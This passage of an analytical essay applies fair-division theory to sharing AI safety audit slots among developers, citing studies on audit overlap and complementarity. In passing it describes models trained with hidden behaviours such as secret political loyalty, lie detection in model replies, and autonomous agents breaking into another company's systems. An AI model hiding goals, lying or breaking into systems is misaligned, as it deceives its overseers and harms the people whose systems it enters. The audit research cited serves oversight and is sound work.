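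Their procedure does not require anyone to know the maximin shares either. It first sets each developer's target to their proportional share, which is never lower than their maximin share. If some developers end up without a bundle, the procedure lowers their targets by a safe amount and starts again. The number of steps grows at most in proportion to *n*⁷*m*⁵, where *m* is the number of slots, which is manageable in theory but not fast. Huang and Zhou have also verified their main results in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

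Because slots are indivisible, raising the guarantee from 2/3 to 7/9 can give a developer a whole extra slot. In the twelve-slot example, developer C values each slot at 2.5 and has a maximin share of 10. Two-thirds of that share is 6⅔, which three slots cover. Seven-ninths is about 7.8, more than the 7.5 that three slots are worth, so the newer guarantee gives C a fourth slot and therefore its full share.

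### Very large groups

The November 2026 proofs by Lin and colleagues and by Feige and Grinberg go much further than 7/9, showing that the unavoidable loss shrinks towards zero as the group grows. Feige and Grinberg's main idea is easiest to see when no item is very small. They round the values slightly, so only a limited number of different values remain. If the items also fall into a limited number of types, there are only so many ways to value them all, so many agents in a large enough group must have identical values. These agents can all use the same partition. The items in a small block of its bundles can also be repacked into the same number of bundles that suit a different kind of agent. Repacking a few blocks at a time serves almost everyone and leaves enough suitable bundles for the rest.

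This depends on group sizes that developers will never reach. Lin and colleagues say their proof works for a loss of ε once log₂ *n* exceeds ε⁻⁸ multiplied by a large constant and a slowly growing factor. To improve on 7/9, ε must be below 2/9, which puts ε⁻⁸ above 168,000. Even if the constant and the other factor were both 1, the group would need at least 2 to the power of 168,000 members, a number with more than 50,000 digits. Feige and Grinberg give an explicit formula for a sufficient group size, and its smallest possible value is about 2 to the power of 5,634, which has roughly 1,700 digits.

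The proofs require groups at least this large. The true thresholds could be far lower, but nobody has shown that they are. The argument also relies on some developers having similar values, and among five developers there may well be no such pair. The loss also shrinks slowly as the group grows. In *Improved Impossibility Bounds for Maximin Share Allocations*, Ezra and Garbuz prove that for every sufficiently large group size *n*, there are cases with an unavoidable loss of at least 1 part in 400,000 (log₂ *n*)².

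### A handful of developers

For small groups, it is better to use results for the exact number of developers. Two developers can always get their full shares if one splits the slots into two bundles and the other chooses first. For three, researchers have raised the original guarantee of 3/4 to 7/8, then 8/9, and then 11/12, which Feige and Norkin proved in 2022. For four, Ghodsi and colleagues have proved a guarantee of 4/5. The table lists these guarantees beside the known limits, each of which comes from an example where no division gives every developer a higher fraction of their share.

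| Number of developers (*n*) | Fraction that is always possible | Known limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 11/12, about 0.917 | 39/40, or 0.975 |
| 4 | 4/5, or 0.8 | 20/21, about 0.952 |
| 5 or more | 7/9, about 0.778 | 1 − 1/*n*⁴ |
| Any number, with at most *n* + 5 slots | 1 | 1 |

The best possible fraction lies between the values in the two columns, but its exact value is unknown for three or more developers. With five developers, it is between 0.778 and 0.998.

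The limit for three developers comes from the nine-slot case. The one for four comes from the eleven-item example by Ezra and Garbuz. Two developers have the first set of values and two have the second:

| Slot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 1 | 17 | 3 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 18 | 84 |
| Second pair | 1 | 14 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 19 | 84 |

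Each developer's maximin share is 21. The first pair can split the slots into {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6}, {7, 8, 9} and {10, 11}, and the second pair into {4, 7, 10}, {1, 5, 11}, {2, 8} and {3, 6, 9}. Ezra and Garbuz checked all 4¹¹ (about 4.2 million) divisions by computer, and in each one some developer gets 20 or less. The two pairs' values differ by at most 3 on any slot, so full shares can be impossible even when developers disagree only slightly.

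The last row of the table, Feige, Sapir and Tauber's result for at most five more slots than developers, can apply to audits by a single specialist team. By the earlier estimate, such a team can complete about twelve evaluations a year. If seven or more developers want its time, there are at most five more slots than developers, so every developer can always get its full share. The shares are modest, though. No developer's share can be worth more than its second-favourite slot, because splitting twelve slots into seven bundles leaves either an empty bundle or at least two bundles with a single slot each.

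With fewer developers or several teams, the number of slots soon exceeds this limit. Hummel has shown that four developers can share ten slots without loss, one more than the general rule allows, so the eleven-slot example is the smallest possible for four developers where this is impossible. Hummel's general result covers six more slots than developers only when there are about sixty developers or more.

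All these guarantees concern the worst case, and clashes seem to be rare. Bouveret and Lemaître ran simulations with values drawn at random from several distributions, and Kurokawa and colleagues note that full shares were possible in every trial. Akrami and colleagues cite a proof that if values are random and uniformly distributed, a simple procedure very probably gives everyone a full share once there are many agents or many items. Developers' values are not random, and several companies may want the same few weeks before a launch, but that competition does not by itself produce the finely balanced numbers behind the known clashes.

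An evaluator with few audit slots to divide can therefore skip the steps of the proof and search directly for the division that gives every developer the highest possible fraction of its maximin share. The theorem guarantees that this fraction will be at least 2/3. Kurokawa and colleagues describe Spliddit, a website two of them helped build, which worked this way. Its users divide goods by spreading a fixed number of points over them. The site first looked for a division without envy, then for one that gave everyone a proportional share, and if neither existed, for the highest possible fraction of the maximin share. Among the divisions that met the standard, it chose the one with the highest total value.

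In May 2016 Spliddit switched to a rule that maximises the product of everyone's values. This rule comes close to eliminating envy, but the fraction of the maximin share it guarantees shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*. Kurokawa and colleagues report that it does much better in practice.

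## Do audit slots add up?

If a developer scores audit slots one at a time, as Spliddit's users scored goods, it cannot report that two slots would reveal the same problems or that one slot is useless without another. In either case, the slots' values do not add up, but several steps of the two-thirds proof need them to. Overlap between slots lowers the fraction that an evaluator can guarantee, and if some slots are useless without others, there may be no fraction it can guarantee.

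### Slots that overlap

Suppose a developer wants audits in order to find its model's failures before the public does. A slot is then worth the number of failures the team would find in it, and a bundle is worth the number of different failures the teams would find between them. Here are three slots and eight failures:

| Slot | Failures the team would find | Value alone |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 |
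| Q | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 4 |
| R | 5, 7, 8 | 3 |

The slots' separate values add up to 12, but all three slots together are worth only 8. Slot R adds 3 failures to an empty bundle, 2 to a bundle that contains only P, and 1 to any bundle that contains Q.

In general, a slot adds the failures that no other slot in the bundle would reveal. The more slots a developer already has, the fewer such failures there can be, so a slot's contribution never rises as the bundle grows. A valuation with this property is submodular. Christodoulou, Christoforidis and colleagues (2025), in *Maximin Share Guarantees for Few Agents with Subadditive Valuations*, use an equivalent condition:

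v(S) + v(T) ≥ v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T) for all bundles S and T.

S ∪ T contains the slots in either bundle, and S ∩ T contains the slots in both. If S is {P, R} and T is {Q, R}, the left side is 7 + 5 = 12 and the right side is 8 + 3 = 11.

The valuation is still submodular if more serious failures count for more. It is also submodular when nobody knows in advance what a team will find, because averaging over the possible lists of failures preserves submodularity.

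Counting failures leaves out reassurance, which developers often want from an audit. The Frontier Model Forum notes that confidence in a model's safety grows when independent parties reach similar conclusions by different methods. Repeating the same test can also be informative. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes describes an exercise in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B on the same question-answering benchmark. The American institute, which had put more work into its prompts, measured a score almost 10 percentage points above the British one. A second team's run on that benchmark would add nothing to a list of failures, but it would show that the first score depended heavily on who did the testing.

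Reassurance often has diminishing returns as well. If teams make independent errors of similar size, averaging two results cuts the typical error by about 29%, and adding a third cuts only another 13% of the original error. But suppose a developer's board will accept a safety claim only after two teams agree on it. The first slot is then worth nothing without a second, so the valuation is no longer submodular.

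### How far evaluators duplicate one another

Some of the closest evidence on overlap comes from an experiment with automated auditors. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. They then set an AI investigator to work out what each model was hiding. The investigator always ran on the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, but its tools varied. With ordinary chat alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. When it could also read transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program, its success rate was slightly lower, at 30.9%, but it did well on different behaviours:

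| Hidden behaviour | Found with chat alone | Found with chat and Petri transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Deferring to users | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |
| Concern for animal welfare | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |

If each set of tools is treated as a slot, and each success rate as an independent chance of finding the behaviour, a chat slot would find 1.20 of the two behaviours on average and a Petri slot 1.22. One of each would find 1.71, about 71% of the sum of their separate averages. Adding a Petri slot to a chat slot would raise the average by 0.51, twice as much as adding a second chat slot.

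That probably overstates the benefit of variety, since Sheshadri and colleagues singled out these two behaviours because the tools differed on them. All the runs also used one investigator, whereas human teams differ in skill and experience as well as in tools.

Researchers have counted overlap more thoroughly for AI programs that search computer code for security flaws. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested ten models on 95 known flaws. One pass found, on average, 68% of what the same model found in four passes, so four passes together found only about 37% of the sum of their separate counts. Using different models helped only a little. Four passes of the best model found 65 flaws, and one pass from each of the four leading models would find an expected 68.

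*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) also points to partial overlap. Scanners in 24 configurations, each run twice, found 265 distinct security flaws in total. The best configuration found 160 and missed about two in five. Yet only 38 of the flaws turned up with just one model. These figures may not carry over to audits, because a fault in code is more clearly defined than a dangerous tendency in a language model.

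The public record of real audits is less precise. According to the Future of Life Institute, the American and British government testers both examined OpenAI's systems for cyber, biological and chemical risks, which suggests considerable duplication. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) suggests less. CAISI found two new security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. AISI submitted more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. But the two teams were looking for different things, so their separate findings don't show how much they would have duplicated each other on the same task.

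### What access, data and compute add to one another

Developers want slots, while evaluators want access and compute, which may not add up either. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to do three audit tasks and varied each network's access, data and compute. *Access* ranged from the audited model's output alone to its hidden layers, the intermediate stages of its calculation. *Data* meant the number of queries or transcripts. *Compute* meant the number of parameters in the auditing network, which are the values it adjusts in training.

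| Task | Models under audit | Queries or transcripts | Parameters in the auditing network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detect whether a developer has reported the model's response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detect lies in a model's replies | 4 language models | 100 to 3,000 | 1,200 to 30,000 |

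Deeper access did little to improve estimates of the gap between groups. It cut the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while a larger auditing network cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. More queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 once the network was reasonably large. This makes sense because the gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which an outsider can already see. An evaluator can therefore estimate the gap using more data and compute instead of deeper access.

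Extra queries could not replace access in the manipulation task. Goyal and colleagues scored detection on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. An auditing network given only the model's yes-or-no prediction stayed at about 0.5, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Adding the raw score behind the prediction raised the result by 0.08 on average, and adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first layer, closest to the input, added 0.05, so the returns to access fell and then rose again. Extra queries did help, up to about 100 per model, when the network received more than the prediction, which makes data and access complements in this task.

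Lie detection came out differently again. The hidden layer closest to the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each layer after it added 0.01 or less. The averages for data and access look like this, with the top-left figure worked out from the reported gain of about 0.17:

| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

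The extra transcripts add 0.17 without the hidden layer but only 0.06 with it, so data and access are imperfect substitutes for this task. Even 3,000 transcripts without the layer do slightly worse than 100 with it. The tradeoff also depends on the model, since more data could make up for the missing layers in the Mistral model. A 25-fold increase in compute added at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts.

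When the auditing networks were tested on kinds of lie they had not been trained on, the average score with full access and the most data dropped from 0.99 to 0.67. For some of these lies, more access or data lowered the score, perhaps because the network had overfitted to the kind it was trained on. Even the weaker fair-division theorems rule this out by assuming that an extra item never makes a bundle worse. An evaluator could ignore the extra layers, but only if it knew they were misleading.

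Goyal and colleagues measured single detection tasks, but an audit involves much more. Their auditing networks learned from examples with known answers, which a real auditor often lacks. Two of the tasks used tiny classifiers with five input values, and the third used a ready-made set of lies. None involved a dangerous-capability test, a team of specialists or a launch deadline. The networks were far too small for estimating how much computing power a large evaluation needs. Goyal and colleagues caution that their curves do not represent every audit task.

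Detection scores also don't measure how much an evaluator values a result. An increase from 0.90 to 0.98 could be worth a great deal to an evaluator that must decide whether to raise an alarm, but nothing to one that would act the same way on either score. The experiments are fairly good evidence against assuming additivity, but they can't tell us the evaluators' actual valuations.

### How much of the guarantee remains

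If slots overlap but never reinforce each other, an evaluator can guarantee every developer some fraction of its maximin share. The fraction depends on how irregular the overlap is. The weakest of the usual conditions is subadditivity, which means that two bundles together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values. Submodular valuations are a special case of subadditive ones. XOS valuations, each of which is the maximum of several additive valuations, form a class between the two.

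| Valuations | Two developers | Three | Four | Five or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1 | 11/12 | 4/5 | 7/9 |
| Submodular | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 10/27, about 0.37 |
| XOS | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5/16, about 0.31 |
| Subadditive | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/14 for 5 to 16 developers |

Christodoulou and colleagues proved the guarantee of 1/2 for up to four developers with subadditive valuations. No higher fraction can be guaranteed in general for these groups, even if all the valuations are XOS. For submodular valuations, 2/3 is the best possible guarantee for two developers, and they found a case with three developers where no more than 2/3 is possible. The best guarantee for three developers who count failures is therefore between 1/2 and 2/3.

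The proof for two developers again uses divide-and-choose, and only the chooser can get less than its full share. For the chooser, the separate values of the two bundles add up to at least what the bundles are worth together, which is at least its full share, so the better bundle is worth at least half that share.

An example with four slots shows why half is the limit. Suppose a biology team and a cyber team each have one slot in week 1 and one in week 2. Developer A will launch after one of these weeks and can only combine slots from the same week, so it values its slots at the largest number it has in either week. Developer B wants one team to study its model in depth, so it values its slots at the largest number it has with either team. Both valuations are XOS. Each developer has a maximin share of 2, because A can split the slots by week and B can split them by team.

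If A gets a whole week, B gets one slot with each team, which it values at 1. If B gets both of one team's slots, A gets one slot in each week, which it also values at 1. Any other division also leaves at least one of them with a value of 1 or less. A's valuation is not submodular, because the week 2 cyber slot adds nothing if A has only the week 1 biology slot, but adds 1 if A has both biology slots.

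For larger groups, *Toward Constant-Factor Maximin Share Guarantees for Subadditive Valuations* (Li and Sun, 2026) raises the XOS guarantee from 4/17 to 5/16 and credits the submodular guarantee of 10/27 to Ben Uziahu and Feige. Under the submodular guarantee, if a developer could secure 27 failures for itself by splitting the slots, an evaluator can always find it a bundle that reveals at least 10, compared with at least 21 under the additive guarantee of 7/9.

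For subadditive valuations, nobody knows whether some fixed fraction works for groups of every size. Li and Sun prove a guarantee of more than 1/(8(1 + log\* *n*)), where log\* *n* is the number of times one must take the base-2 logarithm of *n* before the result is 1 or less. It is 3 for sixteen developers and 4 for 65,536. Their exact formula gives 1/14 for groups of 5 to 16 developers and 1/30 for any larger group that could exist. The proof first builds each agent a bundle worth at least half a share, allowing the same item to appear in several bundles but keeping the number of repetitions small. It then removes the repetitions, which lowers the guarantee more when there are more of them.

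These fractions cover the worst valuations in each class, and mild overlap does much less damage. Suppose no bundle is ever worth more than the sum of its slots' separate values, or less than a fraction *c* of that sum. The evaluator can then ignore the overlap and divide the slots as if values were additive. Each developer's additive share is at least as large as its true share, so its slots have separate values that total at least 7/9 of the true share. The bundle itself is worth at least *c* times that total. In symbols,

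v(A) ≥ c · 7/9 · MMS.

So the two-thirds guarantee still holds when *c* is at least 6/7, that is, when overlap never removes more than a seventh of a bundle's apparent value. If *c* were 71%, as in the hidden-behaviour example, the guarantee would be about 0.55. If it were 37%, as with repeated code scans, the guarantee would be about 0.29, and the evaluator would do better to rely on the submodular result. Nobody has measured *c* for audit slots. Specialist teams with clearly different remits may well come close to 6/7, but two teams running similar tests on the same risk probably won't.

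An evaluator with few slots can still search for the best division, but it now needs a value for each bundle of slots, and twelve slots can form thousands of bundles. If the only problem is that slots overlap in the risks they cover, the evaluator could instead use a list of the risks each slot would cover, with a weight for each risk.

### Two weeks and two teams

Some audit resources are worth more together. When CAISI worked on ChatGPT Agent, for example, its team at first thought the software vulnerabilities it had found were useless to an attacker. The team then combined them with a way of hijacking the AI agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI attributes the result to the team's expertise in both cybersecurity and AI agents. Two narrower teams in separate slots could have missed the attack.

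Earlier access can also make later testing more useful. Early access to the product helped CAISI understand the system before it tested the released version. AISI and OpenAI worked in rounds, with AISI probing the safeguards, OpenAI strengthening them, and AISI probing again. The second round was useful largely because of what had happened in the first.

A small example shows how badly this can affect the guarantee. Suppose an evaluator has one secure test room, free for two weeks, and two expert teams, one for biology and one for cybersecurity. It hands out the two weeks and the two teams as four separate items. A developer can run a test only if it has both a week and a suitable team.

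- Developer A needs the biology team in week 1, when its science model will be ready, or the cyber team in week 2, when its coding agent will be.
- Developer B has the opposite schedule. It needs the cyber team in week 1 or the biology team in week 2.

One suitable pair is worth 1 to a developer. A second pair adds nothing, and a bundle without a suitable pair is worth 0.

A can split the items into {week 1, biology} and {week 2, cyber}, so its maximin share is 1. B can split them into {week 1, cyber} and {week 2, biology}, so its share is also 1. But the evaluator has to choose a single division:

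| One developer gets | The other gets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 and biology | Week 2 and cyber | A has 1, B has 0 |
| Week 1 and cyber | Week 2 and biology | B has 1, A has 0 |
| Both weeks | Both teams | Both have 0 |
| Three items | One item | The developer with three has 1, the other has 0 |
| All four items | Nothing | The developer with four has 1, the other has 0 |

The table covers every division, and it doesn't matter which developer gets which side in the first three rows. Someone always ends up with nothing, so the evaluator cannot promise two-thirds of a share or any other positive fraction. *Fair Division via Quantile Shares* (2023) gives the same kind of example with four abstract goods. It also shows that when valuations have complements, finding a division that gives everyone any positive fraction of their share can be computationally intractable, even if all agents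 have identical valuations and a full-share division therefore exists.

The zeros are extreme. A biology team without a test room could still review the developer's own test designs, a kind of assessment that the Frontier Model Forum describes as an analysis of documents instead of a rerun of the tests. *Exploring Relations among Fairness Notions in Discrete Fair Division* (2025) works out a graded version of the example. Each item is worth *a* alone, and the second item of a suitable pair adds a larger amount *b*. The pair is therefore worth *a* + *b*, which is also each developer's maximin share. An unsuitable pair is worth only 2*a*, and every division leaves someone with that or less. The best fraction that both can get is

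2a / (a + b).

If *b* is twice *a*, this fraction is 2/3. If *b* is three times *a*, it is 1/2, and it approaches zero as the items become useless on their own. So whether an evaluator can offer anything worthwhile depends on how much a developer can do with part of an audit.

Slight dependence does little harm, for the same reason that slight overlap does. If a bundle is always worth between 1 and 7/6 times the sum of its items, dividing the items as if values were additive still gives everyone at least two-thirds of their maximin share. A follow-up test that gains a little value from an earlier one might stay within that limit, but a team that cannot work without a test room certainly exceeds it.

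### Packaging the parts

An evaluator can avoid handing out useless fragments of an audit by making each item a complete one, with a team, a week, the necessary model access and enough compute. Expert time without the matching access is a poor substitute for an audit. Goyal and colleagues recall that in 2026, after autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices but could not query the main model involved.

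However, packaging leaves the conflict between A and B in place and restores the guarantee only by lowering one developer's maximin share. Suppose the evaluator offers one package with the biology team in week 1 and another with the cyber team in week 2. A can use either package, so its share is still 1, but B's share falls to 0 because it can use neither. Giving each developer one package now fully meets the maximin standard, even though B gets nothing it can use. If the evaluator swaps the teams' weeks, A gets nothing it can use instead.

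Extra capacity would solve the problem properly. If the test room could host both teams at once, the evaluator could offer four packages, one for each team in each week. A could then have the biology team in week 1 while B had the cyber team.

Without the extra capacity, someone must decide how to combine the parts into packages before dividing them among developers. Four teams and four weeks can form four packages in 24 ways. Adding four different access arrangements and four different compute budgets raises this to 24 × 24 × 24, or 13,824. The evaluator could ask developers what they need before choosing the packages, but then a developer's answers would affect which packages exist as well as who gets them.

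Standard packages would simplify this choice but waste resources. In the lie-detection experiments, full access raised the score by 0.21 for Mistral's model but by only 0.08 for Google's Gemma, where the reply text alone already gave good results. A package with enough access for Mistral's model would include access that is barely needed for Gemma. The Frontier Model Forum similarly says that checking a developer's existing tests requires documents and perhaps model access, while open-ended testing typically requires more hands-on work with the model.

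Larger packages also make maximin shares coarser. Suppose four developers divide twelve equally useful slots, so each developer's maximin share is three slots. If the evaluator decides that every test needs a retest and groups the slots into six pairs, each share falls to one pair, or two slots. The smaller share may be worth accepting if a single test achieves little without a retest, but a developer that needed only single tests is worse off.

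A developer whose launch slips by two weeks might keep its team and exchange only the week if the two were assigned separately, but a fixed package prevents this. The evaluator could allow exchanges after the division, though each would need another developer with the right week to spare.

Even well-chosen packages can overlap, since two complete audits may find the same failures. If values depart from additivity only in this way, and developers value audits by the number of failures found, an evaluator can guarantee each developer half of its maximin share when there are three or four developers and 10/27 when there are more. These shares are calculated by dividing whole packages, so they may be smaller than shares calculated by dividing the separate parts.

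## Can any slot go to any developer?

Even if the values of audit slots add up, the 7/9 guarantee applies only if the evaluator can divide the slots in any way. But a team may lack clearance to see one company's model, and many of the year's slots may not exist yet when the evaluator has to assign the first ones.

### What "transferable" can mean

"Transferable" could mean that the evaluator can assign a slot to any developer, that a developer can pass its slot on to another, or that developers can compensate one another with money. The theorem requires only the first. In Huang and Zhou's statement of the 7/9 result, an allocation is any partition of the goods among the agents, and nobody trades or pays. The guarantee therefore holds even if each developer must use its slots itself or lose them.

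Letting developers pay each other would allow a stronger guarantee. Suppose a single slot is worth $300,000, $120,000 and $60,000 to three developers. Every maximin share is zero, because one slot can't fill three bundles. In Bronisław Knaster's procedure, the highest bidder takes the slot and pays two-thirds of its bid, or $200,000, into a pool. The other two take a third of their own bids from the pool, $40,000 and $20,000, and all three split the remaining $140,000 equally. If the bids are honest, each developer ends up with more than its proportional share, which is a third of what the slot is worth to it.

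However, two of the three models would still go untested, and one company would have paid its competitors to give up their tests. This defeats much of the purpose of testing, though it may be fair to the companies.

### Slots that one developer cannot use

A team may be unable to test a particular developer's model because the team has a conflict of interest or the model isn't ready on the date of the slot. The developer can then value the slot at zero, since the theorem rules out only negative values. If the procedure gives a developer a slot it can't use, the evaluator can move that slot to a developer that can use it, and no one's bundle will lose value.

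But the excluded developer's maximin share falls, sometimes by a lot. In the earlier example, developer C valued each of twelve slots at 2.5, and its share among three developers was 10. If a conflict of interest rules out four of the slots, C's best split of the other eight is three, three and two, so its share is only 5. Losing a third of the slots halves C's share, and under the 7/9 guarantee C is now sure of only two usable slots instead of four.

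The maximin share is therefore a poor check on eligibility rules. Suppose an evaluator works only with developers that have a secure facility, which a small company can't afford. Every slot is then worthless to that company, so its maximin share is zero and a division that gives it nothing meets the guarantee. Calculating the share as if the company could use every slot wouldn't help, because no division could then give it any positive fraction of that share. A company excluded for a conflict of interest that it created by funding the evaluator has less reason to complain, but its share is also zero. Somebody has to judge the eligibility rules separately, before the division starts.

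### Slots that clash

A different problem is that values aren't additive when a developer can use either of two slots but not both. Suppose its engineers can support only one outside test at a time, and it values a biosecurity slot at 6, a cybersecurity slot in the same week at 5, and a slot in the following week at 4. All three together are worth 10 to it, not 15, because it has to drop the cybersecurity slot.

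A bundle is now worth as much as the best set of slots within it that the developer can use together. In symbols,

v(S) = max over all usable sets F of the sum of v(g) over the items g that are in both S and F.

This valuation is XOS, meaning that it is the maximum of several additive valuations. Each usable set gives one additive valuation, in which the slots in the set keep their values and all other slots are worth zero. In the example, two are enough: one values the three slots at 6, 0 and 4, and the other values them at 0, 5 and 4. Any bundle is worth the higher of its totals under the two.

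The same construction works for any *hereditary* restriction, one under which a developer that can use some slots together can also use any subset of them. The resulting valuation may not be submodular, as in the earlier example of a developer that could combine only slots from the same week.

Li and Sun's guarantee of 5/16 for XOS valuations therefore applies, but timetables have extra structure that allows better guarantees. In *Fair Allocation with Interval Scheduling Constraints* (Li, Li and Zhang, 2021), each job has a length, an earliest start and a deadline, and each agent can do one job at a time. An audit could be such a job, for example a two-week test that must take place in May. Clashes can involve more than two jobs. For example, three one-week tests don't fit into a two-week window, even though any two of them do.

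Li and colleagues prove that every agent can get at least a third of her maximin share. Their method first gives away any single job that is valuable enough, then fills a bag with jobs, even if they clash, until some agent values the bag at a third of her share. That agent keeps the best set she can schedule and returns the rest. For hereditary restrictions in general, Li and Vetta proved a slightly higher guarantee of 11/30 in *The Fair Division of Hereditary Set Systems* (2018).

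*Maximin Shares in Hereditary Set Systems* (Hummel, 2024) raised both results to *n*/(2*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of developers. This is 2/3 for two developers, 3/5 for three and 5/9 for five, and it always stays above 1/2.

The proof uses an extended form of divide-and-choose. It scales values so that each developer's maximin share is 1, and α is the target value for each developer. One waiting developer divides the remaining slots into as many bundles as there are developers waiting, each of which it values at α or more. The evaluator then gives out some of these bundles so that every recipient gets at least α and no developer still waiting values any of those bundles at α or more. Then another waiting developer divides the slots that are left.

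The proof has to show that this next developer can always make enough bundles. Suppose *k* bundles have gone. The developer has lost slots worth less than *k*α to it. It could originally make *n* bundles worth at least 1 each, and one of these falls below α only if it loses more than 1 − α. If more than *k* of them had fallen below α, the total loss would be more than (*k* + 1)(1 − α). That is impossible as long as

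kα ≤ (k + 1)(1 − α), or equivalently α ≤ (k + 1)/(2k + 1).

So at least *n* − *k* good bundles remain, one for each developer still waiting. The condition is strictest when only one developer is left, where *k* = *n* − 1, which gives *n*/(2*n* − 1).

Each bundle given out must contain only slots that the waiting developers could also use together. Otherwise, a waiting developer could see a bundle as nearly worthless because its slots clash, even though it contains several slots that this developer needed for different bundles. The proof therefore works if all developers face the same restrictions, or if the restrictions are nested, so that a developer with more staff can use every combination that one with fewer staff can. In the nested case, the most restricted developer still waiting does the dividing.

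Audit calendars may well meet this condition. If every developer can support one test at a time, the same pairs of slots clash for all of them, and different launch dates only make some slots worth zero to some developers. If one developer can support two tests at once, the restrictions are nested. The restrictions in the earlier example were unrelated because the other developer could combine only slots with the same team. Hummel shows that no guarantee above 1/2 is possible for unrelated restrictions, however many developers there are, so Christodoulou and colleagues' guarantee of 1/2 for up to four developers can't be improved here either.

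No guarantee above 2/3 is possible, even when all developers face the same restrictions on which slots they can use together. Hummel's smallest example has two developers and eight slots. A developer can use slots together only if they all belong to one of the sets {1, 2, 3}, {5, 6, 7}, {3, 4, 6} or {2, 7, 8}. Slots 4 and 8 are worth nothing to developer A, slots 1 and 5 are worth nothing to developer B, and every other slot is worth 1 to each. A can make the bundles {1, 2, 3} and {5, 6, 7}, and B can make {3, 4, 6} and {2, 7, 8}, so each has a maximin share of 3. But each of A's bundles overlaps with both of B's, so if A gets its full share, B gets at most 2, which is 2/3 of its share.

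### Caps on the number of slots

An evaluator might also limit how many slots each developer can have, so that one company doesn't take them all. Kinoshita and Igarashi (2026), in *Maximin Shares with Lower Quotas*, prove a guarantee of 2*n*/(3*n* − 1) for *n* developers with the same cap. This is 3/4 for three developers and 5/7 for five, slightly more than the 2/3 that Hummel and Hetland proved earlier. If slots fall into categories with separate caps, such as two biosecurity slots and one cybersecurity slot per developer, the guarantee is *n*/(2*n* − 1).

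Filling a bag is harder with a cap, because the bag may be full before it is valuable enough. Hummel and Hetland start with the least valuable slots, taking enough that the rest will fit in the remaining developers' bundles. They add better slots until the bag reaches the cap, and then swap its worst slot for a better one.

Kinoshita and Igarashi's results also allow a minimum number of slots per developer. Caps and minimums correct two weaknesses of the maximin share. When six developers divide eleven identical slots, for example, one developer can get six slots while the others still get their maximin share of one each. With a cap of two, five developers get two slots each and the sixth gets one. If there are enough slots, a minimum of one ensures that a developer whose maximin share is zero still gets a slot, though it may be one that the developer can't use.

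The table compares these guarantees with those for free assignment.

| Restriction | Three developers | Five developers | Known limit for three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11/12 | 7/9 | 39/40 |
| One cap on each developer's total | 3/4 | 5/7 | 39/40 |
| A cap for each category | 3/5 | 5/9 | 39/40 |
| Shared or nested clashes | 3/5 | 5/9 | 2/3 |
| Unrelated clashes | 1/2 | 5/16 | 1/2 |

Restrictions can also lower a developer's maximin share. Suppose C's twelve equal slots fall on only three dates, with four teams working in parallel, and C can support only one test at a time. C can then use at most three slots from any bundle, so its maximin share is 7.5 instead of 10.

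### Slots that do not exist yet

The theorem assumes that all slots are available to divide at the same time. An evaluator could meet this condition by publishing a calendar in January and dividing the whole year's slots. Expiring slots wouldn't be a problem, because each developer could value any slot outside its launch window at zero. But a developer may not know in January when its model will be ready, and an audit team may become free at short notice. The evaluator might then have to assign slots one at a time, without knowing what will come up later or being able to take any back.

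Zhou, Bai and Wu (2023), in *Multi-agent Online Scheduling*, prove that no deterministic rule can then guarantee three or more developers any positive fraction of their maximin shares. Their argument adapts each new slot to the evaluator's earlier choices. Here is one version, in which the last slot is worth far more than all the others together:

| Slot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
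| A | 1 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | huge |
| B | 1 | 1 | 100 | 10 | huge |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | huge |

All three developers value slot 1 equally, so call whoever gets it A. The evaluator can't risk giving slot 2 to A as well, because if slot 3 were the last, one of the other two developers would get nothing. So the evaluator gives slot 2 to one of those two. They also value it equally, so call the recipient B and the other C.

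Slot 3 can't go to B, because if only one more slot followed, either C would get nothing or A would have only slot 1, worth 1 against a share of 11. If slot 3 goes to A, then once slots 4 and 5 appear, A holds slots worth 11 against a share of 111, B holds a slot worth 1 against a share of 12, and C holds nothing against a share of 2. Only slots 4 and 5 are left for the three developers, so one of them ends up with less than a tenth of its share. If slot 3 goes to C instead, a sequence of six slots has much the same effect. Replacing the tenfold jumps in value with larger ones can make the fraction arbitrarily small.

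The evaluator fails even if it knows the slots' total value to each developer, because the last slot can be sized to reach that total. Choosing at random doesn't solve the problem either. *Online Fair Division under an Oblivious Adversary* (2026) notes that even when all agents have the same values, the expected fraction that a randomised rule can guarantee shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*n*.

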